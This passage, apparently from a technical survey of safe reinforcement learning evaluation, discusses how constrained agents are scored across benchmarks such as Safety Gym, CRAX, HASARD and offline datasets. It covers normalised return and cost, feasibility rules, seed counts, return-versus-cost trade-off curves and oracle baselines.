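PPO-Lagrangian's normalised return fell from 0.354 at level 1 to 0.126 at level 2, and TRPO-Lagrangian's fell from 0.509 to 0.153. The constrained agents were giving up most of the available return to stay safe. PPO-Lagrangian's violation score also fell, from 0.034 to 0.019, but that doesn't show it was safer at level 2. PPO's costs were much higher there, so the same overshoot gives a lower score.

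The overall average also obscures PPO-Lagrangian's complete failure on one robot. It scored 0.348 on Point, 0.373 on Car and 0.0 on Doggo, which average to the 0.24 in the table. TRPO-Lagrangian scored only 0.054 on Doggo. Both unconstrained algorithms learned to walk Doggo to its goals, so the robot was controllable. The constrained algorithms could learn to avoid hazards when they didn't also have to learn to walk, but they could not learn both together.

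For researchers with less computing power, Ray and colleagues recommend a subset of six environments. Four of the six use the Point robot and five are at level 1, so scores are higher than on the full set. PPO-Lagrangian's return, for example, is 0.38 on the subset and 0.24 on the full set. Comparing a new method's subset score with the full-set average would make the method look far better than it is.

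### What later tuning changed

Ray and colleagues tuned their algorithms by hand and warned that the results might not show each algorithm's best performance. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration*, later tuned a PID-Lagrangian method, which adds proportional and derivative terms to the multiplier. They ran it on six level 1 tasks, using five seeds and the same budget.

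| Task | Return | Episodic cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 26.23 | 25.55 | 0.0251 |
| Point Button | 10.50 | 23.98 | 0.0256 |
| Point Push | 10.50 | 23.55 | 0.0228 |
| Car Goal | 27.46 | 22.68 | 0.0255 |
| Car Button | 1.09 | 24.98 | 0.0255 |
| Car Push | 6.74 | 19.41 | 0.0201 |

In the 2019 plots for Point Goal, no agent reached a return of 30, not even those that ignored cost. A return of 26 at a cost close to the budget therefore means that safety reduces return on this task much less than it appeared to from the 2019 averages. The cost rates are also close to 0.025, the rate at which the average training episode just meets the budget.

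Some of the improvement may not carry over to other tasks, because Sootla and colleagues chose the controller's proportional setting separately for each task, with values from 0.05 to 5. They probably also trained for longer. In a variant of the method called Simmer, which raises the budget from 10 to 25 in steps during training, the last increase came after about 32 million steps, three times the length of the 2019 runs. Results on the hard tasks were still poor. Car Button's return was barely above zero, and on Point Push some seeds reached about 15 while others stopped at 5. The experiments did not include Doggo.

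Simmer's results show that a strict feasibility rule is fragile. On Point Goal, Simmer had a return of 25.24 at a cost of 24.64, so it is feasible, while the ordinary PID-Lagrangian method, with a cost of 25.55, is not. On Car Goal, the ordinary method is feasible at a cost of 22.68 and Simmer is not, at 25.31. The standard deviations of these costs are between 2.7 and 3.8, so the overshoots are well within the noise. If both methods count as feasible on Point Goal, neither dominates, because Simmer has both a lower return and a lower cost rate (0.0177).

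### The unconstrained reference is not a ceiling

Safety-Gymnasium still divides return by PPO's return, but it divides episodic cost by the budget. In the worked example, the tested method's normalised cost is 30/25 = 1.2, which means it is 20% over budget. This is easier to interpret than a violation of 0.143, and it doesn't depend on PPO's results. Ji and colleagues count a reduction in normalised cost as an improvement only while that cost is above 1.

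Their results for 26 single-agent tasks confirm that cost can fall a long way without return collapsing, at least on simple tasks. On the six tasks with a speed limit, PPO-Lagrangian cut the cost by 98% compared with PPO and lost 45% of the return. It stayed within the budget on five of those six tasks and on 14 of the 20 navigation tasks. Results for the Doggo robot had improved since 2019, but not on every task. PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the budget and kept 77% of PPO's return when Doggo had to follow a circle, but no feasible method kept more than 2% when it had to press buttons.

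A normalised return of 1 equals PPO's return, which can be below the maximum. In theory, removing a constraint can never lower the best achievable return, so a perfect unconstrained agent would set the ceiling. But PPO is only one way to train such an agent, and it can fail. On Point Push, RCPO, another Lagrangian method, scored a return of 5.30 with a cost of 0.94. It could outperform PPO by that much while staying within the budget only because PPO learned the task badly.

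Such a score can distort an average. RCPO's mean normalised return is 0.78 over the 20 navigation tasks, but 0.55 without Point Push. A median, or a table of results for each task, would limit the effect of one weak reference run.

The reference also depends on the software. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) compared unconstrained PPO in three libraries. On Ant Velocity, where a four-legged robot runs forward, the average returns were 4,296, 2,607 and 1,781. A constrained agent with a return of 2,000 would score 0.47, 0.77 or 1.12 depending on which library supplied the reference. No library was consistently the strongest, so a fixed correction would not make the scores comparable. Papers that report normalised returns should also give PPO's raw returns, so that readers can convert the scores.

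The same constrained algorithm can also perform differently in different libraries. In a comparison by Ji and colleagues, PPO-Lagrangian's normalised return on Humanoid Velocity was 0.72 in their own library and 0.07 in OpenAI's original code, and both versions met the budget. A difference that large could easily be mistaken for a difference between algorithms, so anyone who compares a new method with a published baseline should run both in the same code.

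The same comparison summarises each implementation by dividing its mean normalised return by its mean normalised cost. This ratio is convenient but conflicts with the idea of a budget, because it can rank a policy that exceeds the budget above one that meets it. An infeasible policy with a return of 2.0 at a cost of 1.5 scores 1.33, while a feasible one with a return of 0.9 at a cost of 1.0 scores 0.9. The ratio can also keep rising as a feasible policy gives up return to lower its cost further, even though the designer has already accepted a cost of 25.

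### Scoring agents that learn from fixed data

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed dataset of past behaviour and cannot explore. There is no cost rate to report, because training involves no new unsafe steps. DSRL, a benchmark for this setting, uses a scoring scheme that Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, set out as

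$$R_{\text{norm}} = \frac{R_\pi - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}, \qquad C_{\text{norm}} = \frac{C_\pi}{d}.$$

Here $R_\pi$ and $C_\pi$ are the policy's return and cost, and $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest returns observed for the task. A policy is safe if its normalised cost is at most 1. If the extremes were 2 and 42, the method from the worked example, with a return of 12, would have a normalised return of 0.25 instead of 0.48.

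This scale does not depend on a PPO run, and it works when returns are negative. But its zero is the lowest observed return, so a score of 0.5 does not mean half the return of some other agent. The extremes are also not true limits. In the experiments of Chemingui and colleagues, one method scored 1.82 on a driving task with a budget of 5. Its cost was almost 25 times the budget, so the high return did not count in its favor.

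The O3SRL paper compared nine methods on eight tasks with three seeds. O3SRL, the method it proposes, was the only one that was safe (within the cost budget) on all eight. If we instead count how often each method had the highest return among the safe ones, O3SRL ties with two others at two tasks each. One of them, CDT, was safe on only two tasks and had the highest return on both, so this count ranks it equal to O3SRL even though it exceeded the budget on the other six.

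### CRAX and the current picture

Tomilin and colleagues report wins and safety percentages for CRAX. A method wins an environment if it has the highest return among the methods with an average cost below 25. Its safety percentage is the share of environments in which its cost is below 25. They tested seven safe methods and unconstrained PPO in 24 environments, made up of eight tasks at three levels each. They trained each method for 500 million steps with ten seeds.

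Besides the fixed penalty, the two Lagrangian methods and P3O, the comparison includes three methods that handle the budget differently. FOCOPS restricts how far each update can move the policy while bounding the expected cost. CRPO has no multiplier. Each update improves the reward if the cost is within the budget and reduces the cost if it isn't. PPO-Sauté adds the remaining budget to the agent's observation.

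| Method | Wins at levels 1, 2, 3 | Total wins | Safe at levels 1, 2, 3 (%) | Safe overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 2, 3, 3 | 8 | 62, 75, 75 | 71 |
| FOCOPS | 1, 2, 3 | 6 | 75, 88, 88 | 83 |
| CRPO | 1, 2, 0 | 3 | 75, 62, 38 | 58 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 88, 100, 100 | 96 |
| Unconstrained PPO | 1, 1, 0 | 2 | 25, 12, 0 | 12 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 100, 50, 88 | 79 |
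| Fixed penalty | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 88, 38, 25 | 50 |
| PPO-Sauté | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 38, 25, 12 | 25 |

No method is best in every environment. P3O has the most wins but exceeds the budget in 7 of the 24 environments. PPO-Lagrangian stays within the budget in all but one, but often by giving up a great deal of return. On Point Goal at level 2, its return was 16.7 at a cost of 7.3, while FOCOPS had a return of 73.3 at a cost of 24.6.

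The totals depend heavily on the mix of tasks. All six of FOCOPS's wins come from navigation tasks and a robot-arm task, while seven of P3O's eight come from tasks in which a legged robot has to walk. FOCOPS barely learned to walk. On a level 1 task where a two-legged robot must avoid stepping in hazards, FOCOPS had a return of 877, against 9,137 for P3O. FOCOPS could easily have come first on a benchmark with more navigation tasks.

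Counting wins also ignores their margin and whether the algorithm solved the task. In the hardest version of Spider Lift, a six-legged robot has to walk with four of its feet off the ground. P3O won with a return of 0.1 because the other safe methods scored 0.0, while unconstrained PPO earned 15.6. PPO's two wins came in environments where its cost was below the budget of 25 without any constraint, so those comparisons were mostly about return.

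Settings unrelated to safety can also change how the methods rank. On Point Push at level 1, FOCOPS won with a return of 64.3, compared with 26.6 for PPO-Lagrangian. Tomilin and colleagues also varied PPO's clipping parameter, which limits how much one update can change the policy. In shorter runs with three seeds, lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised PPO-Lagrangian's return from 25.3 to 81.2, with a safety cost of 24.9. FOCOPS, which doesn't use that parameter, earned 50.3 in the same sweep. The main table therefore ranks the methods only under the settings used.

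All of these results come from agents that receive numerical sensor readings. Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO and three of the safe methods on 64-by-64-pixel camera images, once with the camera on the robot and once with a view from outside. On five of the eight level 1 tasks, no agent, including unconstrained PPO, learned anything useful. On the other three, returns were lower than with sensor readings and the safe methods had more trouble staying within the budget, especially with the outside view.

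### How many seeds a comparison needs

Two runs of the same algorithm can produce quite different policies because they start from different random values. To measure this variation, Tomilin and colleagues trained every method with 20 seeds on all eight tasks at level 1. They calculated 95% confidence intervals for the final return and cost, and expressed the half-width of each interval as a percentage of the average.

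| Seeds | Typical half-width of the interval |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 22% |

With three seeds, an average return of 20 has an interval of roughly 12 to 28, so two methods would have to differ greatly for the experiment to distinguish them. The intervals narrow slowly beyond five seeds, so five is a reasonable minimum for most tasks, though some need more. With ten seeds, the interval's half-width was about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle but still around 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and the task with hazards underfoot, because some runs fail to learn a useful policy.

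A narrow interval from a few seeds does not by itself show that an estimate is reliable. On Point Push and the robot-arm task, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to have similar results and later runs had different ones.

The 2019 Safety Gym experiment and the offline comparison both used three seeds. Averages over many environments vary less than results for one, so the large gap between CPO and the Lagrangian methods is probably real. A narrow lead on a single task is much less reliable. PPO-Lagrangian beat PID-Lagrangian by 34.3 to 34.0 on Point Goal at level 1, but even with ten seeds, that difference is far too small to show which is better.

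### One task, three winners

That same task shows how much the scoring rule matters. The table uses CRAX's results for three methods, whose costs were 25.1 for FOCOPS, 24.9 for PPO-Lagrangian and 10.2 for the fixed penalty. The ratio in the last row uses return divided by PPO's return of 36.6 and cost divided by the budget.

| Scoring rule | FOCOPS | PPO-Lagrangian | Fixed penalty | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
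| Highest return | 37.2 | 34.3 | 27.1 | FOCOPS |
| Highest return with cost below 25 | Excluded | 34.3 | 27.1 | PPO-Lagrangian |
| Highest return with cost below 26 | 37.2 | 34.3 | 27.1 | FOCOPS |
| Normalised return divided by normalised cost | 1.01 | 0.94 | 1.81 | Fixed penalty |

The fixed penalty scores best on the ratio because it used less than half the budget. It missed a chance to earn more return if the designer has chosen 25 as the limit. A designer who suspects that the limit is too loose may prefer the lower cost, but would do better to lower the budget and retrain every method.

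The choice between FOCOPS and PPO-Lagrangian depends on a difference of 0.2 in cost, less than 1% of the budget. Even with ten seeds, the confidence intervals on this task extend about 5% on either side, so the data don't show that one method is feasible and the other isn't. Methods that aim for the budget will often end up this close to it. An experimenter can fix a tolerance before seeing the results, or call a method feasible only when its whole confidence interval lies below the budget, infeasible only when the whole interval lies above it, and undecided otherwise. Under the interval rule, both methods are undecided.

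## Drawing the curve of return against cost

A designer with a real system may want a stricter or looser budget than the usual 25. To choose one, the designer needs to know how much return would increase with each extra unit of cost. That requires results at many budgets, which form a trade-off curve.

### The ideal curve

Let $J_r(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy and $J_c(\pi)$ its expected episodic cost. The ideal trade-off curve is the best return at each budget:

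$$V^*(d) = \max_{\pi}\,\{\,J_r(\pi) : J_c(\pi) \le d\,\}.$$

This curve is a property of the task and doesn't depend on any training algorithm. It can't fall as the budget grows, because every policy that meets a budget of 20 also meets a budget of 25.

The curve is also concave, which means that each extra unit of budget adds no more return than the one before. Altman's theory of CMDPs explains why by describing a policy through its occupancy measure, $x(s,a)$. This is the expected number of steps per episode in which the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. If the state includes the step number, finding the best policy becomes a linear programme:

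$$\max_{x \ge 0}\; \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} c(s,a)\,x(s,a) \le d,$$

$$\sum_{a} x(s',a) = \mu(s') + \sum_{s,a} P(s'\mid s,a)\,x(s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s'.$$

Here $\mu(s')$ is the probability of starting in $s'$, and $P$ gives the probabilities of moving between states. The last condition is needed because the agent can act in a state only as often as it starts or arrives there. Any $x$ that satisfies the conditions corresponds to a policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $x(s,a)/\sum_{a'}x(s,a')$.

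Suppose $x_1$ is the best solution for a budget $d_1$ and $x_2$ is the best for $d_2$. Because every condition is linear, a weighted average of the two is also valid. Its cost is at most the weighted average of the budgets, and its return is the weighted average of the returns. The best policy at that averaged budget must do at least as well, so the curve can't fall below the straight line between any two of its points.

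An agent can achieve the same average by picking one of the two policies at random at the start of each episode and following it until the episode ends. This argument doesn't require the agent to observe the full state, so concavity also holds for agents that learn from camera images.

The slope of the curve is the optimal Lagrange multiplier. Let $g(\lambda)$ be the highest value of $J_r - \lambda J_c$ that any policy can reach. The duality theory of linear programmes gives

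$$V^*(d) = \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\,\big[\,g(\lambda) + \lambda d\,\big].$$

If $\lambda^*$ is the minimising value at budget $d$, using it at any other budget $d'$ gives an upper bound:

$$V^*(d') \le g(\lambda^*) + \lambda^* d' = V^*(d) + \lambda^*(d' - d).$$

The right-hand side is a straight line with slope $\lambda^*$ that touches the curve at $d$ and never passes below it. Where the curve is smooth, this line is the tangent, so a multiplier of 0.2 means that one more unit of budget adds about 0.2 to the return. At a corner, $\lambda^*$ can take any value between the slopes on either side. Once the budget exceeds the cost of the best unconstrained policy, the curve is flat and the multiplier is zero.

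Comparing returns at two neighbouring budgets is a more reliable way to estimate the curve's local slope than using the final multiplier from a Lagrangian run. In principle the multiplier also estimates this slope, but implementations often rescale rewards or advantages, which changes the multiplier's units.

### An example with three policies

Suppose a task has three useful policies. The table gives their returns and costs, and their scores when a fixed penalty $w$ replaces the budget.

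| Policy | Return | Cost | Score at $w=0.8$ | Score at $w=0.4$ | Score at $w=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | **10** | 10 | 10 |
| C | 25 | 20 | 9 | **17** | 23 |
| B | 30 | 50 | −10 | 10 | **25** |

With a budget of 25, C alone leaves 5 units unused and B alone exceeds the budget. The best solution uses C in five-sixths of episodes and B in one-sixth. The average cost is $\tfrac{5}{6}\cdot 20 + \tfrac{1}{6}\cdot 50 = 25$, and the average return is $\tfrac{5}{6}\cdot 25 + \tfrac{1}{6}\cdot 30 = 25.83$. Mixing A and B equally also costs 25 but returns only 20.

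The ideal curve therefore runs in straight lines from A to C to B. Its slope is 0.75 up to a budget of 20, 1/6 from there to 50, and zero afterwards. With a fixed penalty, A is optimal above 0.75, C between 1/6 and 0.75, and B below 1/6. As the designer lowers the penalty, the cost jumps from 0 to 20 to 50. No penalty makes the mixture with a cost of 25 the only optimum. C and B tie with every mixture of the two when the penalty is exactly 1/6, and only the budget determines the right proportions.

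A Lagrangian method can have trouble here too. Its multiplier may hover around 1/6 while the policy switches between C and B. The average cost over many updates can then be close to 25, but the final saved policy may have a cost of 20 or 50.

The mixture also works only if the constraint applies to average cost, since one episode in six costs 50. If every episode had to stay within the budget, and each policy cost the same in every episode, the best choice for a budget of 25 would be C alone. The curve would then be a staircase, with a return of 10 for budgets below 20, 25 for budgets from 20 up to 50, and 30 for budgets of 50 or more. A staircase is not concave, so the result above doesn't hold for per-episode limits.

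### Four ways to draw a measured curve

Nobody can compute $V^*(d)$ exactly for a simulated robot with a neural-network policy, so researchers train a set of agents and plot each agent's return against its cost. They generate the set in several ways.

| What the experimenter varies | What the points describe | What the plot leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Return and cost of one method under different safety requirements | Whether a better method could earn more at the same cost |
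| Fixed penalty | Return and cost at different prices for safety | Mixtures between corners, and any stretch of the curve that the chosen penalties skip |
| Initial multiplier | How early caution affects training, usually at a single budget | How return depends on the budget |
| Algorithm | The best results among the methods tested | Why the points differ, since the methods and their tuning both change |

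Varying the budget comes closest to estimating $V^*(d)$. The horizontal axis should still show the cost each agent incurred, with the budget as a label. For example, an agent that trained with a budget of 15 and finished at a cost of 22 is evidence about the return at a cost of 22.

Each point depends on how well its policy was trained. If evaluation is accurate, the point is a lower bound on the ideal curve, because a better policy may exist at the same cost. An experimenter can join two points with a straight line, since choosing randomly between the two policies for each episode can achieve any average on that line, given the right probabilities. Picking the best of many noisy runs favors those that scored well by luck, so the chosen policies need to be evaluated again on fresh episodes.

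### Results from varying the budget

In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with budgets of 15, 25 and 35. The agents adapted to each budget in every environment. Tightening the budget by 10 reduced return much more than loosening it by 10 raised return.

On a concave curve, tightening the budget loses more return than loosening it by the same amount gains. In the three-policy example, the best returns at budgets of 15, 25 and 35 are 21.25, 25.83 and 27.5, so tightening from 25 to 15 loses 4.58, while loosening from 25 to 35 gains only 1.67. But the CRAX result doesn't establish that the ideal curves are concave. A tight budget can also make learning harder, so that the agent loses return that a better algorithm would have kept. The experiment used only one algorithm, so it can't separate this effect from the shape of the ideal curve.

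Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) ran a similar test on agents with a first-person view. Their benchmark, *HASARD*, has six tasks built on the video game Doom, such as collecting health items without picking up harmful ones. They trained PPO-Lagrangian at the lowest difficulty with one budget above the default and one below it. The agents again kept to each budget, and stricter budgets lowered return. On some tasks, the change in return was disproportionate to the change in budget.

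The offline scores that Chemingui and colleagues used for O3SRL divide cost by the budget, so a normalised cost of 0.8 means a cost of 4 under a budget of 5 but 32 under a budget of 40. An average of such scores over several budgets can summarise how well a method keeps to its limits, but it isn't a point on any curve. To draw the trade-off from a budget sweep, the experimenter has to convert each score back to a raw cost and plot the budgets separately.

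### Results from varying the penalty

In HASARD, Tomilin and colleagues also trained agents with four fixed penalty weights on each of the six tasks. The table shows the return and cost for three of the tasks. In Precipice Plunge, the agent earns reward for descending a cave and incurs cost when a fall damages its health. In Collateral Damage, it fires rockets at enemies while neutral figures move nearby.

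| Penalty weight | Precipice Plunge: return, cost | Remedy Rush: return, cost | Collateral Damage: return, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 609.65, 408.35 | 94.94, 50.49 | 109.61, 41.34 |
| 0.5 | 441.61, 399.14 | 57.04, 23.06 | 86.67, 33.23 |
| 1.0 | 196.93, 2.29 | 18.30, 6.03 | 64.79, 24.60 |
| 2.0 | 203.46, 1.20 | 0.00, 0.03 | 30.41, 8.55 |

On Precipice Plunge, raising the penalty from 0.1 to 0.5 barely changed the cost, but raising it to 1 cut the cost from 399 to about 2. The three-policy example predicts this kind of jump between corners. Here it plausibly reflects a switch between two behaviours, leaping to the bottom of the cave and following the winding path down. In the benchmark's heatmaps, a reward-only agent leaps and a PID-Lagrangian agent takes the path. A designer who wanted a cost of 50 would learn little from these four runs about the return available at that cost.

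Raising the penalty from 1.0 to 2.0 on the same task gave a higher return and a lower cost. With perfect training, a higher penalty cannot increase the return. The gain is small, so variation between runs is the most likely explanation.

On Remedy Rush, the task with the health items, an agent trained with a penalty weight of 2.0 collected almost nothing. On Collateral Damage, an agent trained with the same weight still earned a return of 30, so the right penalty varies between tasks as well as between CRAX's difficulty levels.

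Points from this sweep can't go on the same plot as HASARD's main results, because the two evidently use different settings or scales for return. On Precipice Plunge, the sweep lists a return of 609.65 with a penalty of 0.1, while the main results list only 243.42 for an agent with no penalty.

The main results on their own contain a useful check on budget methods:

| Method on Precipice Plunge, level 1 | Return | Cost |
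|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained PPO | 243.42 | 475.62 |
| Fixed penalty of 1.0 | 237.72 | 0.69 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 231.53 | 43.91 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 147.24 | 44.96 |

The two Lagrangian methods reached a cost level between the extremes, as a budget can in theory. But both earned less than the fixed penalty did at almost no cost. The ideal curve never falls as cost rises, so the best return at a cost of 44 must be at least as high as at 0.69. Both Lagrangian points therefore lie below the curve, PPO-Lagrangian's far below it. Meeting a budget doesn't show that an agent has found the best return available within it.

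### Curves that use the cost of training

Some plots look like trade-off curves but put the total safety cost accumulated during training on the horizontal axis. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) includes such plots for its method, SRPL. SRPL trains a model to predict how many steps separate the agent from an unsafe state, and adds the prediction to the agent's observation. The aim is to keep early accidents from making the agent too cautious in every situation.

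The tests used two tasks. In one, a robot hand has to turn a pen without dropping it, and in the other, Ant, a four-legged robot, has to run without falling. The budget was varied for CPO, and the initial Lagrange multiplier was varied for CSC, an algorithm that filters out actions it predicts to be risky. Each point shows the final return and the total number of failures during training, and the ellipse around it shows the variation between runs.

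As the settings became stricter, failures and return both fell for every agent. Adding SRPL gave a better trade-off between the two, and its advantage grew as safety became more important. With the budget used for the main pen experiments, SRPL raised CPO's return from 4,154 to 7,176 and cut failures during training from 6,667 to 4,797.

Training can also fail at the strict end of the range. Dropping the pen ends the attempt, so an episode's cost is at most 1, and a budget of 0.1 allows one drop in ten episodes. When Mani and colleagues lowered CPO's budget to 0.01, the agent learned not to move the hand at all. They attribute this to heavy penalties early in training, which stopped the agent from exploring. The resulting point has very few drops but almost no useful behaviour, so it doesn't measure how well a successfully trained agent could turn the pen at that drop rate.

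Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPO*, trained a PID-Lagrangian method with and without SHAPO, varying only the initial multiplier across several values and using five seeds. Before each policy update, SHAPO finds a nearby policy that performs worse and calculates the direction of improvement from there. In a simplified case, they show that this gives more weight to rare unsafe actions and less to rare safe ones. SHAPO improved the combination of return and training cost at every initial multiplier.

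This sweep supports a claim about safer learning but provides little information about $V^*(d)$. If every run converged perfectly, all the final policies would have the same return and satisfy the same budget, whatever the starting value. The points would still differ in how much cost the agents incurred during training. This kind of plot also need not be concave, because the total cost of training depends on the algorithm as well as the task.

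SHAPO also had a small advantage in tuning because Mani and colleagues searched for good values of its two extra settings but kept the original algorithm's settings fixed. Those fixed settings came from published, already tuned code, which makes the comparison fairer, but tuning the baseline again would have been a stronger control.

SHAPO also lowered the 95th percentile of episodic cost on Ant, while the original algorithms reduced the average without consistently reducing the worst outcomes, a difference that a plot of average cost can't show.

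### Comparing many algorithms without choosing a budget

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi et al., 2025) covers industrial planning problems such as scheduling power stations, managing stock and blending fuels. It plots algorithms as points and first identifies the Pareto-efficient ones, those for which no other algorithm has both a higher reward and a lower cost. It then compares which algorithms would be best under different preferences.

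They then rescale reward and cost to between 0 and 1 within each environment and calculate

$$S_\alpha = \alpha \tilde{R} - (1-\alpha)\tilde{C}$$

for 101 evenly spaced values of $\alpha$ from 0 to 1. At $\alpha = 0$ only cost matters, and at $\alpha = 1$ only reward does. The algorithm that wins at the most values of $\alpha$ is the best performer.

For policies A, C and B from the earlier example, the rescaled rewards are 0, 0.75 and 1, and the rescaled costs are 0, 0.4 and 1. A wins at 35 values of $\alpha$, C at 36 and B at 30, so C is narrowly the best performer.

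The score has the same limitation as a fixed penalty, because maximising it is equivalent to applying a penalty of $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ to the rescaled cost. Suppose a policy D has a return of 15 and a cost of 15. It is Pareto-efficient, since A has a lower return and C has a higher cost. But D doesn't have the highest score at any $\alpha$, because it lies below the line from A to C. D is still the best of the four policies if the budget is 15 and mixing policies is not acceptable.

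The rescaling can also change the winner. Suppose the comparison includes a poor algorithm with a return of 20 and a cost of 200. C beats this algorithm on both measures, so the algorithm isn't Pareto-efficient. But if the rescaling covers every algorithm, the costs of A, B and C shrink to 0, 0.25 and 0.1. B, which has the highest cost of the three, now wins at 63 values of $\alpha$, C at 26 and A at 12. Ramanujam and colleagues acknowledge that rescaling can shrink large differences in cost and favour methods with high rewards.

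Of the eight algorithms tested, TRPO-Lagrangian did best overall. It was Pareto-efficient in seven of the eight environments in the main comparison and performed best in three. It met the cost budget of 25 in only five, so an algorithm can be Pareto-efficient and still exceed the budget.

Pareto efficiency is also relative to the other methods tested. In an environment that models chemical production, TRPO-Lagrangian was the only Pareto-efficient algorithm, so it matched or beat every competitor on both reward and cost. But no algorithm reached what Ramanujam and colleagues call reasonable optimality, which they define as a reward within 35% of the optimum and a cost below 25.

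This check is possible because most of the environments involve no randomness. A conventional optimisation solver can find the best plan that breaks no constraints, which gives an exact point on the ideal curve at a budget of zero. Robot benchmarks rarely have such a reference. The solver's reward is optimal only among plans that break no constraints, so an agent with a positive cost might earn more by breaking them. In the one environment with random machine failures, the solver received information about every failure in advance, so its result is an upper bound that agents may be unable to reach.

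### Why measured curves can be jagged

The proof that the curve is concave assumes the best policy at every budget. A measured curve connects the policies that training happened to find, so it can bend or fall for reasons unrelated to the task.

Variation between seeds can distort the curve's shape. In the three-policy example, CRAX's typical five-seed interval of 22% would be about 5.7 on either side of the return of 25.83. The return rises by only 6.25 between budgets of 15 and 35, so a curve measured with five seeds could easily appear flat or falling.

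Learning can also fail at some budgets and succeed at others. HASARD shows how much return a standard run can miss. Tomilin and colleagues trained a PID-Lagrangian agent for 300 million steps on the hardest level of Remedy Rush. They trained another for the same number of steps, split equally across the three difficulty levels from easiest to hardest. On the hardest level, the first agent had a return of 6.65 at a cost of 3.89, and the second had 18.82 at 4.90. The small difference in cost is unlikely to account for a return almost three times as high.

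CRAX reports a similar case on its hardest version of Walker Pathway, where a two-legged robot must avoid stepping in hazards. Agents trained on it directly were too cautious and left much of their budget unused. Agents that started from a policy trained on reward alone made better use of the budget. On a robot-arm task, however, every method except FOCOPS exceeded the budget when started this way. The starting point can therefore move a measured curve in either direction.

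The set of available actions also affects the measured curve. HASARD normally gives agents a simplified set, but experimenters can switch on the game's full controls. When they did, PPO-Lagrangian's return fell on every task, for example from 42.40 to 26.43 on Volcanic Venture and from 147.24 to 40.84 on Precipice Plunge. Tomilin and colleagues note that more options should, in theory, allow better solutions, so the ideal curve should have risen or stayed the same.

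Neural networks add a further restriction. The linear programme allows any policy, including one that chooses at random between two different routes. Many robot policies instead choose actions from a single bell-shaped distribution, which can't easily represent a choice between going left and going right around a hazard. The best policy of this kind may earn a lower return at an intermediate budget than a mixture of two such policies would, so a dip in a carefully measured curve may be real for that type of agent.

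### Why one budget is weak evidence

Most comparisons report a single budget for each task. Suppose two methods have these returns, and both meet every budget:

| Budget | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 20 | 12 |
| 25 | 24 | 25 |
| 35 | 25 | 29 |

A paper that tested only a budget of 25 would report a narrow win for Method 2. It would miss that Method 1 is far better under a strict budget and that Method 2's lead grows under a loose one. SRPL's plots show a real case of this kind, in which the method's benefit depended on how strict the safety setting was.

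A single budget may not create a trade-off between return and cost. Unconstrained PPO met the budget on two of CRAX's level 1 tasks, Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway, and none of the four constrained methods whose training Tomilin and colleagues examined ever exceeded it. If PPO's policy is close to the best, the ideal curve is flat at the budget of 25, and a higher budget would not increase return.

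To measure a trade-off, an experimenter can first train an agent on reward alone and record its cost. Budgets well above that cost should make little difference, so the tested budgets should be lower, with at least one near the strictest level the designer might require. The experimenter needs at least three budgets to see a bend in the curve. With two methods and five seeds, three budgets require 30 training runs per task. A HASARD run takes about two hours on one GPU, so the comparison would take around 60 hours per task.

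## Building an oracle trained on the true safety signal

Every method in the comparisons so far trained on the benchmark's own cost. Suppose instead that an agent learns a cost from human judgments of what is unsafe. It finishes with a return of 20 and a true cost of 24, within a budget of 25. The policy is feasible, but we can't tell from these numbers whether 20 is a good return. The learned cost may have penalized safe shortcuts, or the task may allow no more than 20 within the budget.

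An oracle helps separate these explanations. It is a method trained with the true cost or other safety information that the tested method does not receive. The oracle gap is the difference in return and true cost between the two methods at the same budget.

### What an oracle is not

Unlike an unconstrained reference, an oracle has to stay within the cost budget. On CRAX's Point Goal task at level 1, staying within it lowered the return by roughly 2.3, from 36.6 for PPO to 34.3 for PPO-Lagrangian. If an agent with a learned cost had a return of 30 on this task, it would be 6.6 below the unconstrained reference and 4.3 below the oracle, and only the 4.3 could be due to not knowing the true cost.

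An oracle is a trained agent, not the mathematically optimal policy, whose return is $V^*(d)$. It can therefore fail even when trained on the true cost. PPO-Lagrangian did so on Doggo in 2019, and a method that matched that oracle would also have failed.

Some papers use "oracle" to mean a source of labels. *Imitate the Good and Avoid the Bad* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2023) uses an oracle to sort episodes into good ones, which the learner imitates, and bad ones, which it avoids. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) gives language-model agents a "danger oracle" that supplies one bit per step indicating whether the action was unsafe. The method under test takes these labels as input, whereas a reference oracle is a separate agent that trains on the full signal.

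*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent that learned a reward function from people's choices between pairs of short video clips. The paper compares it with a second agent, for which a program made the choices by always preferring the clip with the higher true reward, and a third trained directly on that reward. The difference between the first two agents shows the effect of human judgment, while the difference between the second and third shows the effect of learning from choices instead of the reward itself. Only the third agent is an oracle in the sense of a reference point.

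Using a labelling program may be circular, because anyone who can build one could perhaps write the safety rule directly. Gallego replies that recognising a dangerous action is easier than explaining it. For example, a reviewer may notice that pushing a box caused harm without being able to say that the danger depends on the direction of the push. This is a good reason to study learning from labels, but a program that computes labels from the true cost makes no mistakes, so experiments with it can underestimate the gap that human labels would produce.

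### Hidden scores, from gridworlds to Safety Gym

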